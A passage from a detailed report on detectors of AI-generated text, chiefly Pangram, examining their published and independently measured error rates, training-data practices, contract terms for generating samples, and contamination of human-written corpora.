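| Creative writing | 300,000 | 1.51% | 0.02% | 4,500 |
| English learners | 165,000 | 1.44% | 0.01% | 2,400 |
| Student writing (not mined) | 23,000 | 0.75% | 0.04% | 170 |
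| E-mail (not in training) | 16,000 | 6.60% | 0.00% | not searched |
| **Average of the ten genres** | | **2.29%** | **0.02%** | |

Training stops improving at a few hundred thousand human documents, but a company still has a use for 28 million. It searches the rest for documents that the detector wrongly flags as machine-generated. By these estimates, only the five largest genres contain enough mistakes to fill the quota of 10,000, even in the first round, and the supply shrinks as the detector improves. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, a million documents contain only 200 mistakes.

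### Problems with the 2024 figures

Emi and Spero write that performance on student writing "does not change" after mining, and they conclude that a lack of large-scale training data is holding the model back in this genre. But their table shows the false positive rate falling from 0.75% to 0.04%, and it isn't obvious whether the text or the table is wrong. If the text is right, student writing is a clear case of a shortage of labelled text hurting detection, but if the table is right, the detector improved nearly twentyfold on student writing by learning from its mistakes in other genres, and the shortage mattered much less.

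Their figures for e-mail conflict too. The table shows the rate falling to zero for e-mail, which neither model had trained on. Elsewhere, Emi and Spero report a rate of 0.8% on the Enron messages after mining, without training on e-mail. They report zero errors only after training on Enron messages and testing on 1,000 held-out ones. The overall figure weights all ten genres equally, so replacing the zero with 0.8% would raise it from 0.02% to 0.10%, still a large improvement on 2.29%.

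The table also leaves out recall, so part of the improvement may come from the detector flagging fewer texts of any kind. Other results make it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement. On the company's own benchmark of 1,976 documents, the detector was 99% accurate. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught more than 97% of the texts from each of eight models, five of them closed. But Emi and Spero don't report how recall changed between the first model and the one trained with mining, so the benefit of mining alone is somewhat uncertain.

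Pangram also tested the detector on seven open models whose text was not in its training data. At the same 1% false positive rate, it caught at least 99.6% of the texts from each. Some of these models may have been easy to detect. Vicuna, for instance, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which would have helped a detector trained on ChatGPT's output. Even so, the company evidently did not need text from every model in circulation, or the weights of the closed ones.

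### What the company reports for Pangram 4

The company has continued to publish error rates by genre, which show large differences that the averages hide. In January, *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reported that the detector wrongly flagged 0.03% of nearly 63,000 pieces of academic writing in English but 3.50% of nearly 13,000 poems. In May, the company released a version that caught more text from GPT-5.4 and other new models, and *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) put the rate for poems at 0.49%. *Pangram 3.1* also explains that the company tunes the detector so that a false positive is five times less likely than a missed machine text.

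The company released Pangram 4 on 29 July 2026. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it wrongly flags 0.0041% of human documents, about one in 24,000, and misses 0.3396% of machine texts, about one in 300. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), the model is six times larger than its predecessor and makes a fourteenth as many false positives. Because the model also grew, better data may not be the only reason for the improvement.

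*Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) describes the company's test sets. Kharisma works for a business that sells an AI blog writer and checks its own drafts with Pangram. The false positive rate comes from a million English documents in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, so the detector must have flagged about 41 of them. The false negative rate comes from about 520,000 English texts by 26 models. The detector missed 0.61% of the texts by Grok 4.3, the highest rate for any of the models, and 0.13% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest.

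Glickenhaus and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.9916, which can't have been computed from the same texts and scores as the two error rates. A detector that catches 99.66% of machine texts while flagging almost no human ones must have an AUC above 0.996, because recall can't fall when the threshold is lowered. They may have computed the AUC on harder texts, or from a raw score that differs from the detector's final label.

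The detector misses more machine text in other languages. According to company figures reported by Kharisma, it misses 1.24% of machine texts across 18 languages, with higher rates in French (1.78%), Persian (3.17%) and Urdu (5.32%). False positives remain rare, and the worst rate is 0.036%, for Ukrainian. A flag on an Urdu text is therefore about as reliable as one on an English text, but a clean result is less reliable. The detector doesn't accept texts under 50 words, and the company warns of more errors on templated writing, technical manuals and text full of mathematics.

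### Outside tests on human writing

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, compared Pangram with two other commercial detectors, Originality and GPTZero, and an open one based on RoBERTa. They matched human-written passages with text from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of their study, describes Pangram's error rates as essentially zero on medium and long passages and slightly higher on short ones. Kharisma reports 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020, and a false positive rate of 0.001 for Pangram, which would be about two passages. The rates were 0.002 for Originality and 0.007 for GPTZero.

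In mid-2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 495 human passages of about 500 words each. The passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists who had published before 2022. Pangram flagged none of them.

The largest outside test so far is also the only one of these three to cover Pangram 4. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the web is machine-written. As a check on their other detectors, they ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 randomly chosen pages that a web archive had saved before 2022, and it flagged two of them.

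The 3/*n* rule applies only when a detector makes no mistakes. With two mistakes, the 3 becomes about 6.3. The table gives the resulting 95% upper bounds on the false positive rate.

| Test | Version | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* | In use in 2025 | 1,992 | About 2 | 0.32%, or 1 in 320 |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 495 | 0 | 0.61%, or 1 in 165 |
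| Visokay and colleagues | 4 | 20,100 | 2 | 0.031%, or 1 in 3,200 |

Even if Pangram had flagged none of the 1,992 passages, the bound would have been 0.15%, more than 35 times the rate the company now advertises. Epoch AI's bound may be too low, because the group took five passages from each author. If Pangram classifies all of an author's passages the same way, the sample is closer to 99 independent texts, and the bound rises to about 3%.

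The two flags among the web pages are compatible with the company's claim. At a rate of 0.0041%, a sample of that size would produce 0.8 flags on average, and two or more about one time in five. The result is equally compatible with a true rate several times higher than the advertised rate.

People who use detectors care most about the kind of writing they have to judge. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined applications to an American master's programme from before and after ChatGPT's release. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, and Pangram 3.1 labelled at least one as machine-written for 0.3% of the applicants from before ChatGPT. If the errors fell on essays independently, that is about 0.06% per essay. The rate was much higher when essays labelled as a mixture of human and machine writing were also counted, so a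 university's false positive rate would depend heavily on which labels it acted on.

### The price of a test

To confirm a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a tester would need to check at least 73,000 human texts and get no false flags. The Decoder reports that Pangram 4's API costs $0.05 per 100 words, so checking 73,000 essays of 500 words each would cost about $18,000. A fair test would have to be larger and cost more, because a detector with a true rate of exactly 0.0041% would usually produce at least one false flag in a test of this size.

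Cost has already limited several tests. Visokay and colleagues analysed more than 5 million web pages, but because Pangram charges by the word, they used it on only a small sample and cut each page at 750 words. *SnapJudge* (2026) introduces a detector for mathematical writing but, because of the API budget, compares it with Pangram 4 on only 3,000 pairs of human and machine passages. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a teacher with seven years of students' reading responses tested about fifty per semester, which cost around $30. Pangram classified all 278 responses from before ChatGPT as human, which puts the upper bound on its false positive rate at about 1.1%.

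The company offers free API access to some researchers. This makes larger tests affordable, but it also means the company helps decide who can run them.

### Outside tests on machine writing

Outsiders have found much larger gaps between the company's figures and their own for missed machine text. Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro two kinds of prompt and collected 297 passages from each kind. One kind was a plain request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". The other showed the model five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style.

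| Passages | Pangram missed | GPTZero missed | Originality missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitating an author, all | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitating a blogger | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitating a fiction writer | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitating a scientist | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram did worst on Gemini's imitations of scientists, missing 16 of 33. The company's card for version 3.3 gives a miss rate of 0.00% on 48,443 machine-written academic texts. The two results probably differ because of the prompts. A synthetic mirror copies the topic and length of a human text, and at most its opening sentences, whereas Epoch AI gave the models about 2,500 words of an author's prose. Papers in a scientific field also follow shared conventions, which may make a scientist easier to imitate than a novelist.

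Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss because a model had written each entire passage. Counting Pangram's mixed verdicts as detections would lower its miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%. The other two detectors also did poorly on the same genre, so the weakness isn't unique to Pangram's training data.

Visokay and colleagues found a larger gap in other languages. On a multilingual collection of essays, papers, news and social media posts, Pangram 4 missed 29.2% of the machine texts, compared with the company's figure of 1.24%. The machine texts came from 2023 models, which a detector trained for 2026 models might be expected to handle easily. Some of the difference may come from the choice of languages and genres.

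Their results on RAID also imply a high miss rate for Pangram 4. A smaller Pangram model, which anyone can download, caught 72% of the machine texts. Pangram 4 missed 4% of those texts and 36% of the rest, so it missed about 13% overall (0.72 × 4% + 0.28 × 36%). The company reports that version 3.3 missed only 0.93% of a random sample from RAID. The two tests may have used different parts of the benchmark, which includes both unaltered texts and texts altered to escape detection. On newer material, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study mainly of chatbots used as detectors, found that version 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully machine-written documents.

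Pangram's low false positive rate has held up much better in tests outside the company than its low false negative rate. This is partly because the company tunes the detector to avoid false accusations. It is also because human writing from before 2022 is fixed, and the company has searched millions of examples of it for false positives, whereas anyone can invent a new way of prompting a model.

### Testing a detector without seeing its data

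In 2024 Emi and Spero drew their human documents from open datasets, so a rival with enough money could have assembled a similar pool. According to Emi and colleagues, the human text behind version 3.1 included material that Pangram owned or had licensed privately, and the company generated all the machine text itself. Outsiders can therefore no longer rebuild the corpus.

Pangram released part of its work in the first half of 2026. It published 60,000 training examples covering news, creative writing, reviews and educational web pages, with machine text from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also published the training code and two small detectors trained on these examples. The licence forbids commercial use, and the company says nobody should use the detectors to enforce rules in schools or workplaces.

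The released detectors look almost as good as the commercial one on text similar to their training data. On the test set that came with that data, the larger released detector and Pangram 3.2 both made no errors in telling human texts from fully machine-written ones. But on a separate set of 91 human texts, apparently a well-known collection of essays by non-native English speakers, the larger released detector wrongly flagged 5.5%, while Pangram 3.2 flagged none.

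The difference is large on ordinary web pages. Visokay and colleagues set the released detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human benchmark texts. At that threshold, it flagged 1,593 (7.9%) of the 20,100 pages from before 2022. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, neither of them among those 1,593. The released detector's false positives tended to cluster on particular websites, which suggests that page templates were triggering it. A search through millions of human web pages would find and correct this kind of mistake.

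This comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the private corpus, because Pangram 4 is also a different and probably much larger model. Only the company could find out by training the same network on both sets of data, because no one else has both. Outsiders also can't rerun the 2024 saturation experiment, find out whether the 98% limit depended on the choice of network, or check which of the two figures for student writing is correct.

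Private training data also makes outside tests harder to interpret, because a detector may recognise a text as human only because that text was in its training set. Emi and Spero didn't know what their competitors GPTZero and Originality had trained on, so they copied some of their test texts by hand from individual websites to avoid overlap. Anyone testing Pangram now has the same problem. Epoch AI used well-known authors whose work is easy to find online, and Visokay and colleagues used public pages. The admissions essays are better evidence in this respect, because applicants had sent them privately to one university.

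The company has reasons not to release its data. The corpus is expensive, competitors could copy it, and some private licences may forbid sharing. Publishing the full detector would also help people evade it, since they could test rewritten text against it as often as they liked without paying or being noticed. The company could still let an independent auditor examine the corpus under a confidentiality agreement, which would at least show whether a given test set overlaps with it.

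Pangram is also a closed model, and the company can withdraw old versions just as OpenAI withdrew GPT-3. It planned to support Pangram 3 only until 30 September 2026. The admissions study and Epoch AI's results depend on versions 3.1 and 3.3.2, so outsiders may need a different detector to repeat either test.

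## GPT-5.4 and after: new models, contract terms and withdrawn access

Pangram released version 3.2 of its detector on 27 February 2026 (Thai, 2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*), and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 six days later. The detector had not been trained on any text from GPT-5.4, so its results over the following weeks showed how a leading supervised detector performs on text from an unseen model.

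### One hundred abstracts in March and in May

Ren and colleagues took 100 abstracts of scientific papers from 2010 and had several models rewrite each one. They asked the models to summarise the abstract, write a new one from the summary and check the grammar, without asking them to disguise anything. Pangram 3.2 detected nearly all the rewrites by older models and labelled all the originals as human. But it labelled 66% of GPT-5.4's versions as fully human. With only 100 abstracts, that figure could be off by about nine points either way, but even at the low end more than half would go undetected.

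The researchers tested the detector again after Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May, and it did much better on GPT-5.4. They presume that the company had retrained it on labelled text from the new model. This is likely, because Masrour (2026) wrote in March, in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?*, that Pangram would add GPT-5.4's output to its training data. Outsiders can't see that data, so they can't confirm this. The card for version 3.3 by Masrour and colleagues lists no change under "Model Training", but this probably refers to the training method, not the texts.

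Masrour's own test of version 3.2 had a very different result. Pangram got access to GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's API within an hour and generated 1,141 samples for a variety of uses. The detector labelled 1,135 of them, or 99.5%, as fully machine-generated. It also caught all ten answers to a set of creative prompts, including one for a story about a snowy owl arriving in New York.

The gap between 99.5% and 34% is too large to be due to chance. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length may have mattered, and that their prompt and abstracts may have been unlike Pangram's training data. The prompt alone can't explain the gap, because the detector caught older models' rewrites produced with the same prompt. The new model alone can't explain it either, because the detector caught nearly all of Masrour's samples. Most plausibly, the detector could handle an unfamiliar model or an unfamiliar prompt,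 but not both together. Ren and colleagues saw something similar in small detectors they trained themselves, where changing both the model and the prompt lowered detection more than changing only the model.

If so, a company's test on the day of a release can be too optimistic. Masrour generated the 1,141 samples with Pangram's synthetic data pipeline, so they probably resembled the detector's training texts in everything except the model that wrote them. In August 2025, *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* (Emi, 2025) stated that Pangram had not failed on any language model to date. In May 2026, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that for some weeks its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It reported that version 3.3 was three times better than 3.2 on text from GPT-5.5 Pro and more than four times better on text from Claude Opus 4.7. It also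 said that false positives had fallen overall but risen slightly for human writing passed through Google Translate.

### Ten weeks, of which access took an hour

Pangram's version 3.3 came out 69 days after GPT-5.4. The company spent almost none of that time waiting for OpenAI, since it had API access on the first day. Training can also be quick. Emi and colleagues report that version 3.1 took three days to train on eight graphics processors. Pangram may have spent the rest of the time generating text, checking for new false positives and working on the update's other aims, such as better results on documents of over 2,000 words.

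Detector training also lags behind the release of open models. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4, Pangram tested a detector trained on text from Llama 2 and Llama 3 but not yet on text from Llama 4. Anyone with the hardware could run Llama 4, but someone still had to generate the text, retrain the detector and release the updated version.

Training on text from an open-weight model doesn't make a detector better at catching other models' text, either. Ren and colleagues trained small detectors on single sentences from five models, three of them open-weight and two closed. Each detector nearly always caught over 89% of the sentences from the model it had trained on. The one trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of those from gpt-oss-120b, although both models are open-weight. Detectors tended to transfer better between models with similar prose. Across pairs of models, a measure of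 that similarity had a correlation of 0.755 with how well detectors transferred, and detectors trained on one Gemini model did comparatively well on others in the family. The researchers treat this as suggestive because they had so few pairs.

A detector builder may not need much text from a new model. Ren and colleagues had each model rewrite 2,500 abstracts, and training a detector took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) used only about 25 texts from each class to train a simple classifier on the internal features of an unmodified general-purpose language model. On generators missing from the training data, the classifier had an AUC of 0.893, compared with 0.831 for a detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 samples. When Smirnov gave both methods the same data, however, fine-tuning did better with four of five network designs.

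Lowering a detector's threshold is a poor substitute for samples from new models, even as a temporary measure. When one of Smirnov's detectors was set to catch 90% of the text from unseen generators, it also flagged 69% of the formal human writing in unfamiliar collections. Smirnov argues that such detectors mostly measure how predictable a text is, and that careful, formal human prose is predictable too.

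### Learning from the texts that people submit

Ren and colleagues propose closing the gap after each release with test-time adaptation, which updates a detector on the unlabelled texts it is used to check. The method relies on similarities between texts from the same model. A single essay from an unfamiliar model may be hard to recognise, but several hundred will share patterns that the human essays around them lack. The researchers mention two professors who asked students to admit using chatbots without permission. An unusually large share of the replies contained "sincerely apologize", which suggested that many students had asked a chatbot to write the apology.

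The detector uses a collection of texts known to be human and an unlabelled batch of submissions. It picks the rule that passes every known human text and as few texts in the batch as possible. Suppose a batch contains 600 human essays and 400 by a new model. A rule that passes all human writing must pass the 600, so it passes the fewest texts when it flags all 400 machine essays. Nobody has to know in advance which essays those are.

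The same argument works for any mixture. Let λ be the share of the batch that people wrote, and *m* the share of the machine texts that a rule lets through. A rule that passes all human text then passes a share of the batch equal to

λ + (1 − λ)*m*,

which is smallest when *m* is zero. The detector never needs a labelled example from the new model.

In practice the detector has to estimate λ, and its main version does this by comparing scores. If 10% of the known human texts but only 6% of the batch score above a certain "human" level, then about 60% of the batch should be human, provided no machine text scores that high. The detector sets aside the 60% of the batch that looks most human, treats the remaining texts as machine-generated and trains on them. It then estimates λ again and repeats the process.

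On the five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, this method caught about as much machine text as a supervised detector trained on labelled text from the same model, and sometimes more. Another version also used labelled machine text from a different model. Ren and colleagues expect that a practical system would combine the two sources, starting from a well-trained supervised detector. They also found that text rewritten to escape detection often got past Pangram, while their adaptive detectors detected it much better.

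The method works only under certain conditions, and people who check other people's writing can't count on all of them:

- **The known human texts must resemble the human texts in the batch.** If 50 of the 600 students write about a subject that is missing from the known texts, nothing protects them. The rule would pass fewer texts by flagging those students too, so the training would push it in that direction.
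- **Human and machine writing must differ enough for some rule to separate them.** The ceiling set by total variation distance applies to adaptive detectors as much as to any others.
- **The batch must contain enough machine text of a similar kind.** In the tests across models, half of the unlabelled sentences were machine-generated. A further experiment found that fairly small amounts were enough, but a teacher with twenty essays, two of them from a new model, has very little to learn from.

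False positives are also a problem. In one test the adaptive detector caught 99% of machine sentences with a balanced accuracy of 94.4%, so it wrongly flagged about 10% of human ones. Single sentences are harder to judge than whole essays, and the researchers used a small network, so a commercial version might do far better. They did not test whether it could approach the false positive rates Pangram advertises. They also consider changes in human writing harder to handle than new models.

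A company such as Pangram receives a steady supply of submissions and could try this without access to a new model, though its customers would have to accept that it trains on their texts. Academic researchers usually have no such supply, so they would still need to generate machine text themselves.

### What the contracts allow

Anyone who generates text through an API accepts the owner's terms. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement bars business customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. It exempts models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided the customer does not distribute them or make them commercially available to others. Because a detector is a classifier, the exemption appears to cover a detector that the customer keeps in-house.

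OpenAI (2023) had already included the exception in its business terms of August 2023. A copy of the OpenAI agreement that a software reseller stored in May 2026 still refers to a "Permitted Exception". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current agreement to 1 January 2026 and had recorded no change to it by 21 October. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, take precedence wherever they conflict with the agreement. The exception probably still applies, though its details could have changed.

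The ban's effect on a published detector depends on whether the detector competes with OpenAI. One can argue that it doesn't, because it produces a label and not prose, and OpenAI withdrew its own public detector in 2023. But customers can pay to use OpenAI's models to classify text, and an exception for classifiers would serve little purpose if the ban never applied to them. The table shows how much depends on the answer.

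| What a customer does with OpenAI's output | If a detector does not compete | If a detector competes |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a detector and keeps it in-house | Allowed | Allowed by the exception |
| Publishes the detector's weights | Allowed | Outside the exception |
| Sells access to the detector | Allowed | Outside the exception |
| Publishes the output as a corpus | The clause on competing models does not forbid it | The same |

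A company that sells a detector could negotiate its own terms, because the agreement lets an order form override the standard ones. A university group that wants to publish its weights is less likely to have a lawyer who will ask for such terms.

The last row is the most favourable to dataset builders. The agreement gives customers whatever rights OpenAI has in the output, and the ban concerns developing models, not sharing text. But dataset builders can't control how others use a corpus, and someone could train a rival chatbot on it. Such terms had a documented effect on one detection dataset, *MULTITuDE*, which has a non-commercial licence. The licence limited who could use the corpus but did not prevent its creation.

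The agreement also distinguishes a customer's own output from responses that OpenAI's models generate for other people. Under that wording, machine text that a detector company receives from its users, or that a researcher gathers from the web, is not the company's or researcher's output. Test-time adaptation might therefore avoid the contractual question as well as the need for access. Copying answers by hand from ChatGPT's web page, as HC3's builders did, could be contractually riskier than paying for the API, because OpenAI's consumer terms include the ban on competing models but not the exception for classifiers.

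Google's terms for its Gemini API also bar customers from using it to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competitors, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Here too, whether a developer may use the models to build a text detector depends largely on whether the detector counts as a competitor.

Masrour generated text from new closed models in 2026, as did Ren and colleagues, and neither reports being prevented by terms of use. Pangram, which sells a detector, says openly that it trains on text from the newest models, and it would be unlikely to advertise this if it expected their owners to object. However, builders who gave up on a project because of the terms might not have written about it.

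Model owners may become stricter because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Someone building a detection corpus can look like a distiller to the owner, since both send thousands of prompts and store the answers. Identity checks or lower usage limits could therefore slow corpus builders down, though this harm is not documented. Smaller projects would be affected less, because requesting a few thousand abstracts is much less conspicuous than generating the tens of thousands of mirrors that a round of Pangram's hard negative mining can require.

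### Models released to a few people, or withdrawn

Outsiders can normally use a new closed model soon after it is announced. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and made it available in the API the next day. Since June, however, the US government has twice interrupted this routine.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption.

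The detector company Originality still got the text it needed from Claude Fable 5. *Is Claude Fable 5 Content Detectable?* (Gillham, 2026) describes how the company tested its detectors on the model when it came out. Originality chose 1,000 human texts on subjects such as health, finance and the arts, and had Fable 5 write a counterpart to each. Its three detectors caught between 95% and 97.8% of the Fable 5 texts, although none had trained on the model's output. Gillham mentions the withdrawal but doesn't report that it affected the test, or that Anthropic's terms caused any problems.

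For nineteen days, nobody could have started such a collection or added a genre to one. But a withdrawal also stops users from producing new text with the model, so there is less need for samples while it lasts. A limited release is worse for detection, because some people can use the model but detector builders may not be among them. Lawfare reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. During such a period, a detector could be run on the model's text before its builders had any to train on. Test-time adaptation is meant for this situation. The harm is plausible, but the evidence on Fable 5 suggests it need not be large, since Originality's detectors did well on a model they weren't trained on. Builders can't rely on this, though, because Pangram caught only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts.

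### When the label on a sample is wrong

A tester who queries one model may receive an answer written by another. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes the trouble that independent testers had with Fable 5 before its withdrawal. Anthropic screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In the company's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered any prompt the screening caught. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. API customers received a refusal unless they had chosen to let Opus 4.8 answer.

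Evaluators have documented the effect on tests of the model's abilities. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index. On a test of long computer tasks, the evaluators counted refusals on about 35% of them. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

If a detection corpus labels text only as "human" or "machine", an Opus 4.8 answer mistaken for Fable 5 is still correctly labelled, though the builder will overestimate how much Fable 5 text the corpus contains. If the corpus is for training a program to name the model that wrote a text, the label is wrong. Refusals are a problem in both cases because they remove whole subjects. A builder who wanted Fable 5 to rewrite scientific abstracts might end up with plenty of astronomy and hardly any virology. A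 detector could then learn to label virology abstracts as human, unless the builder also removed the human abstracts whose counterparts were missing.

Anthropic also required users of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because it did not want to share its private questions. Some corpus builders would face the same choice, since they may have to send a student's essay to the model's owner to make a synthetic mirror of it. A university that promised its students confidentiality might not allow that. No detection team is on record as refusing to use Fable 5 for this reason.

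A model can also change while keeping its name. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it continually revises its models, and that results for earlier ones come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from the figures first published. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 without changing its name. A corpus whose texts are labelled only "GPT-5.6" may therefore mix the output of different models. Builders can reduce the problem by recording the date and, where the API offers one, the exact version. RAID's builders couldn't record an exact version for Cohere's "command" model, which was unnumbered.

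### Models that no longer exist

OpenAI has shut down GPT-3, so the GPT-3 part of RAID can't grow. This is the clearest documented harm to a detection dataset. A builder who finds a mistake in text from a retired model can delete the affected samples but can't replace them.

Detectors still have to recognise text from retired models, because that text remains online. Anyone who wants to measure how much of the web was machine-written in 2023 has to recognise the prose of that year's models, and people who check older theses or articles have the same need.

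Repeating the GPT-5.4 experiment requires both the language model and the detector, and either can be retired. Pangram replaced version 3.2 in May and, as The Decoder reported, planned to retire Pangram 3 altogether after September. Researchers can run GPT-5.4's abstracts through Pangram 4, but that would test a different detector. They can no longer find out whether version 3.2 failed because of the prompt, the length of the abstracts or their subject.

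## Human writing: why the other half of the corpus is running short

Dataset builders can usually replace a retired model with another one, but they have no substitute for recent human writing, because they can't be sure which recent texts people wrote. Most therefore use only texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) applies this rule to a training set of more than 370,000 human texts. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, a benchmark from November 2026, still takes its academic writing from papers from 2020 and 2021.

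An early cut-off date can remove most of a collection. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, started with 1,006,218 questions and answers from the website Zhihu and kept the 25,833 posted before 2020, or 2.6%.

### How machine text gets into the human half

Collecting newer text carries a large risk of including machine-generated writing. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The crawl includes old pages, so the share among pages written in 2026 is presumably higher. Choosing well-known websites reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since the estimate is still 11.6% for the most heavily linked domains, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, compared with 27.5% for the least linked.

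Some researchers use recent text anyway. *Triospect* (2026) treats 1,000 introductions to computer-science papers as human-written, although 400 of them date from 2023 and 2024. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) does the same with recent thesis abstracts from Charles University in Prague, "for simplicity". The commercial detector Plagramme flagged 4% of a sample from 2020–21 and 11% of a sample from 2023–25. The researchers note that the higher figure may reflect chatbot use, but each sample had at most 100 abstracts, so the difference could also be due to chance.

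Even a few wrong labels can ruin a measurement of false positives. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 recent articles in the belief that people wrote them all, but models wrote 20. A good detector catches 19 of those 20 and wrongly flags one of the 980 human articles. The tester counts 20 false positives and reports a rate of 2%, about twenty times the true rate of 0.1%. In general, if a share *c* of the supposedly human texts is machine-generated, the measured rate is

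(1 − *c*)*f* + *cr*,

where *f* is the true false positive rate and *r* is recall. When *f* is very small, the measured rate depends mostly on *cr*, so better detectors get worse scores. A detector that caught only 10 of the 20 machine articles would have a measured rate of 1.1% and look like the safer choice.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, ran into this problem when they used Google's language model Gemini 4 Carbon as a detector. It flagged one of 9,687 English texts that they trusted to be human (0.01%) as machine-generated. It also flagged about four (0.5%) of 812 new articles that Pangram 4.1 had labelled as human. Nobody can verify who wrote those four, so they may be Carbon's mistakes or Pangram's.

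Wrong labels do even more damage in training, because a detector learns most from the examples it appears to get wrong. If it gives a machine-generated text a 99.9% probability of being machine-generated, labelling that text human pushes its score 999 times as strongly as the correct label would.

Hard negative mining would find exactly these wrong labels. Pangram's version treats every flagged document in its pool as a false positive, which is safe only if people wrote the whole pool. If the pool were 1,000 recent web pages, 240 of them machine-generated, a detector with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 238 machine pages and one human page. The search would then add all 239 to the training data as human writing. Deleting the flagged pages instead would keep the machine pages the detector missed and remove the one human page it could have learned from.

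### Old writing goes out of date

Text from before 2022 avoids most of this contamination, but people's writing changes over time. To measure the effect, Ren and colleagues supposed that language models had become common just after 2010, leaving detector builders with no trustworthy human text from later years. They trained detectors on 2010 abstracts from the preprint server arXiv and machine rewrites of them, then tested the detectors on abstracts from 2010 to 2020, when people still wrote practically all abstracts.

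One of the methods was a widely used estimator that uses the frequencies of words and phrases to estimate what share of a collection is machine-generated. It put the share at 2.3% of sentences for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was close to zero in both years. The researchers also trained a small supervised detector that judged sentences one at a time. It wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020. A likely reason is that scientists had taken up new subjects and phrases that were missing from the human writing used to train the detector.

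Test-time adaptation helped with this too. The researchers gave the detector known machine text and an unlabelled batch from the year being tested, so it could learn what current human writing looked like. Its false positive rate was 9.8% on writing from 2010 and 10.2% on writing from 2020. But this version was worse at catching machine text, and Ren and colleagues don't know whether it would keep working after many more years of change.

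Drift may already be distorting estimates of how much scientists use chatbots. Supervised detectors trained on abstracts from 2020 and applied to abstracts from 2023 and 2025 estimated more than three times as much growth in machine text as the adaptive detector did. Pangram 3.3.2's estimate was close to the adaptive detector's. This suggests that a large, professionally built training set can withstand the drift for now, though nobody knows the true share of machine text in those years.

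In outside tests of Pangram's false positives, Visokay and colleagues, Epoch AI, and Isley and colleagues all used human writing from before ChatGPT, so their results can't show how often Pangram flags newer human writing as machine-generated. Some benchmarks use much older writing, such as the news articles from 2005 to 2011 in *C-HAT-Bench*.

A fifteen-year-old whose essay a teacher checks in 2026 was about eleven when ChatGPT came out, so no collection from before 2022 can contain that student's writing at fifteen. Today's teenagers have also grown up reading chatbots' prose, and Ren and colleagues expect such reading to influence how people write. If that influence makes human and machine writing more alike, it will lower the best accuracy any detector can reach.

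### Ninety-one essays by non-native writers

Even collections of older texts can leave out whole groups of people. The best-known evidence of harm comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders through seven popular detectors. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum.

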